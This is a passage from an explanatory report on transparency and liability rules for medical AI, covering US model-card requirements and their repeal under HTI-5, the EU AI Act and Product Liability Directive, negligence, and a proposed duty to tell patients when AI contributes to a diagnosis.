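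Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the rule defines a predictive tool as any technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from training data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists source attributes that include the developer, the source of funding, the output, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Nonalgorithmic also lists known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

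The card also had to report whether the tool used certain demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments. This was the rule's closest requirement to disclosing features, but it covered only inputs. A card for Delphi-2M could have listed the model's inputs, but not the source of each diagnosis, a feature its developers discovered later. A card for an X-ray model could have truthfully said that race was not an input, even if the model inferred race from the images.

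As of early December 2026, the requirement is about to end. ONC's page on the proposed HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, announced a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model cards. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But it still removes the model cards, along with the duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The Government Accountability Office's report on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, with a few parts following on January 1.

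According to *Nonalgorithmic*, the federal nondiscrimination rule is the only rule left for tools that the FDA does not review. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A model that infers race from other data has no such input, so a hospital that checked only the input lists would miss it.

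### The EU's AI Act and its device regulations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A medical model counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an independent body under the EU's device regulations. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for a hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. They must also be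 able to interpret its output, taking account of the interpretation tools available.

Neither article specifies how good those tools must be. The wording does not clearly prohibit a developer from supplying the kind of heat map that looked the same after researchers randomised the network's weights.

The technical file goes further than the instructions, but it is written for assessors and authorities, not doctors. It must set out the system's general logic, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". That last requirement is the closest that either US or EU law comes to asking developers what a model relies on. Developers can easily meet it for a heart-risk calculator with seven inputs, but for a network with 22 million weights, one assessor might expect a serious investigation and another might accept a sentence about the input image.

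Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only when the decision relies on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. A model is not on that list simply because it is a medical device.

A developer can keep one technical file for both the AI Act and the device regulations, and the body that assesses the device checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. The device regulations already require clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale, and the AI Act adds rules on training data, automatic logs and human oversight.

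None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to medical devices, because the Act covers them through EU product law. The earlier date applies to systems on the Act's own list, which includes those for triaging emergency patients, so a triage tool may face the duties sooner and also fall under the right to an explanation.

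The duties could still change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

### Who could have foreseen the error

A patient harmed by a wrong prediction might sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Under negligence law, each is liable only for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. If the model is opaque, all three have an excuse, because the doctor saw only a score, the hospital bought a product that had passed its tests, and the developer did not know what the network had learned.

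Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact mechanism. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a pneumonia network would use a metal token in the X-ray. But since Zech and colleagues published their study in 2018, developers have had reason to expect that an X-ray network may detect which hospital an image came from and perform worse on images from other hospitals. A developer who never tested a model at a new hospital would struggle to argue that a failure there was unforeseeable.

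Disclosure can also shift responsibility from a model's developer to its users. If the developer of an electrocardiogram model warns in the instructions that its scores depend on the recording machine, a hospital that changes machines without checking the scores has ignored a known risk. The fault is more likely to lie with the developer if it knew about this dependence and did not mention it. Developers thus have a legal reason to warn about everything they can think of, whether or not they have found out what the model relies on.

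Courts usually judge doctors by what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who departs from standard care because of an opaque score, and turns out to be wrong, has little defence beyond the score itself. Ignoring the score and giving standard care is legally safer, but it can mean rejecting correct advice, which was the more serious mistake in the head-CT trial by Gaube and colleagues.

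The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A model's opacity can therefore help a patient's claim under the directive, although it makes negligence harder to prove.

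Developers can still avoid liability in most cases by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is weak when a model relied on features that identify the hospital, because testing at another hospital would have exposed the problem. It might be stronger if the harm came from features that nobody has identified, such as those that models use to predict a patient's sex from a retinal image.

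### Telling patients that AI took part

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, begins with a patient whose doctor reports that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. According to Rodriguez, current US law does not require anyone to mention the algorithm, and nobody could have explained how it reached its result if it had been wrong.

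Informed consent law requires doctors to disclose facts that bear on a patient's decision to accept or refuse care. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, an influential 1972 ruling, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Many states instead require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Rodriguez argues that a reasonable patient would consider an AI system's part in a diagnosis important. Courts already treat who makes a medical decision as relevant, for example when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside service reads a scan.

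Rodriguez therefore proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule". Doctors would have to tell patients when AI is more than a background tool and contributes meaningfully to a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not have to explain how the AI works, and patients would have no veto over its use and no right to an all-human alternative.

The main practical advantage of this rule over a duty to explain is that doctors could follow it even with a completely opaque model. But it is hard to say when AI takes a meaningful part, because software that only reorders a radiologist's reading list can still influence which scan gets prompt attention. Hospitals unsure whether the rule applies might put a notice on every consent form, and patients would soon stop reading it.

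AI's involvement may also matter less to a patient than how often the AI is wrong for similar people. A notice that AI was involved would not tell an African American man that Artera's low-risk category was less reassuring for men like him than for others. His doctor could tell him the study's estimate, and how uncertain it is, without knowing any of the features the software uses. Under the *Canterbury* standard, this information seems at least as important as the software's involvement.

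### Arguments for explanation and for performance evidence

Regulators and some developers support disclosure. The California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC about its plan to drop them. The FDA's fourth criterion is based on a related idea, that people who can see the basis of a recommendation will use their own judgement. The 1990s pneumonia team gave up its neural network because the developers could not check it for faults that nobody had thought of. Such faults are the best reason to demand an explanation, since a performance test reveals only the failures that its data contain.

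ONC, which had created the cards, came to doubt that they were useful. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC also said clinicians rarely opened the cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards.

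Other critics of explanation want more evidence instead. Epic argued that hospitals should judge its sepsis model by how patients fare, and London and Ghassemi argue for validation in general. Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021) recommends that regulators' reviews include audits by race, sex and age. The brief points out that a radiologist often does not know a patient's race, and so could not notice that a model was making worse decisions for one group.

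HTI-5 does not make that exchange. Much of the cards' content was performance evidence, so for tools outside FDA review, the rule ends a federal duty to disclose either kind of information. ONC's point that clinicians rarely read the cards is a good argument against relying on them at the bedside. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and that some said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and monitor such tools. Those teams can still demand the same information in their contracts, though small hospitals will have less power than large ones to insist on it.

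The same post gives an example of what performance records can show. In a Medicare pilot, AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers thus approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. People could see from these records that the AI's refusals needed checking, even without knowing which features it relied on. However, someone had to keep the records, and the public learned of the pilot's problems through a lawsuit.
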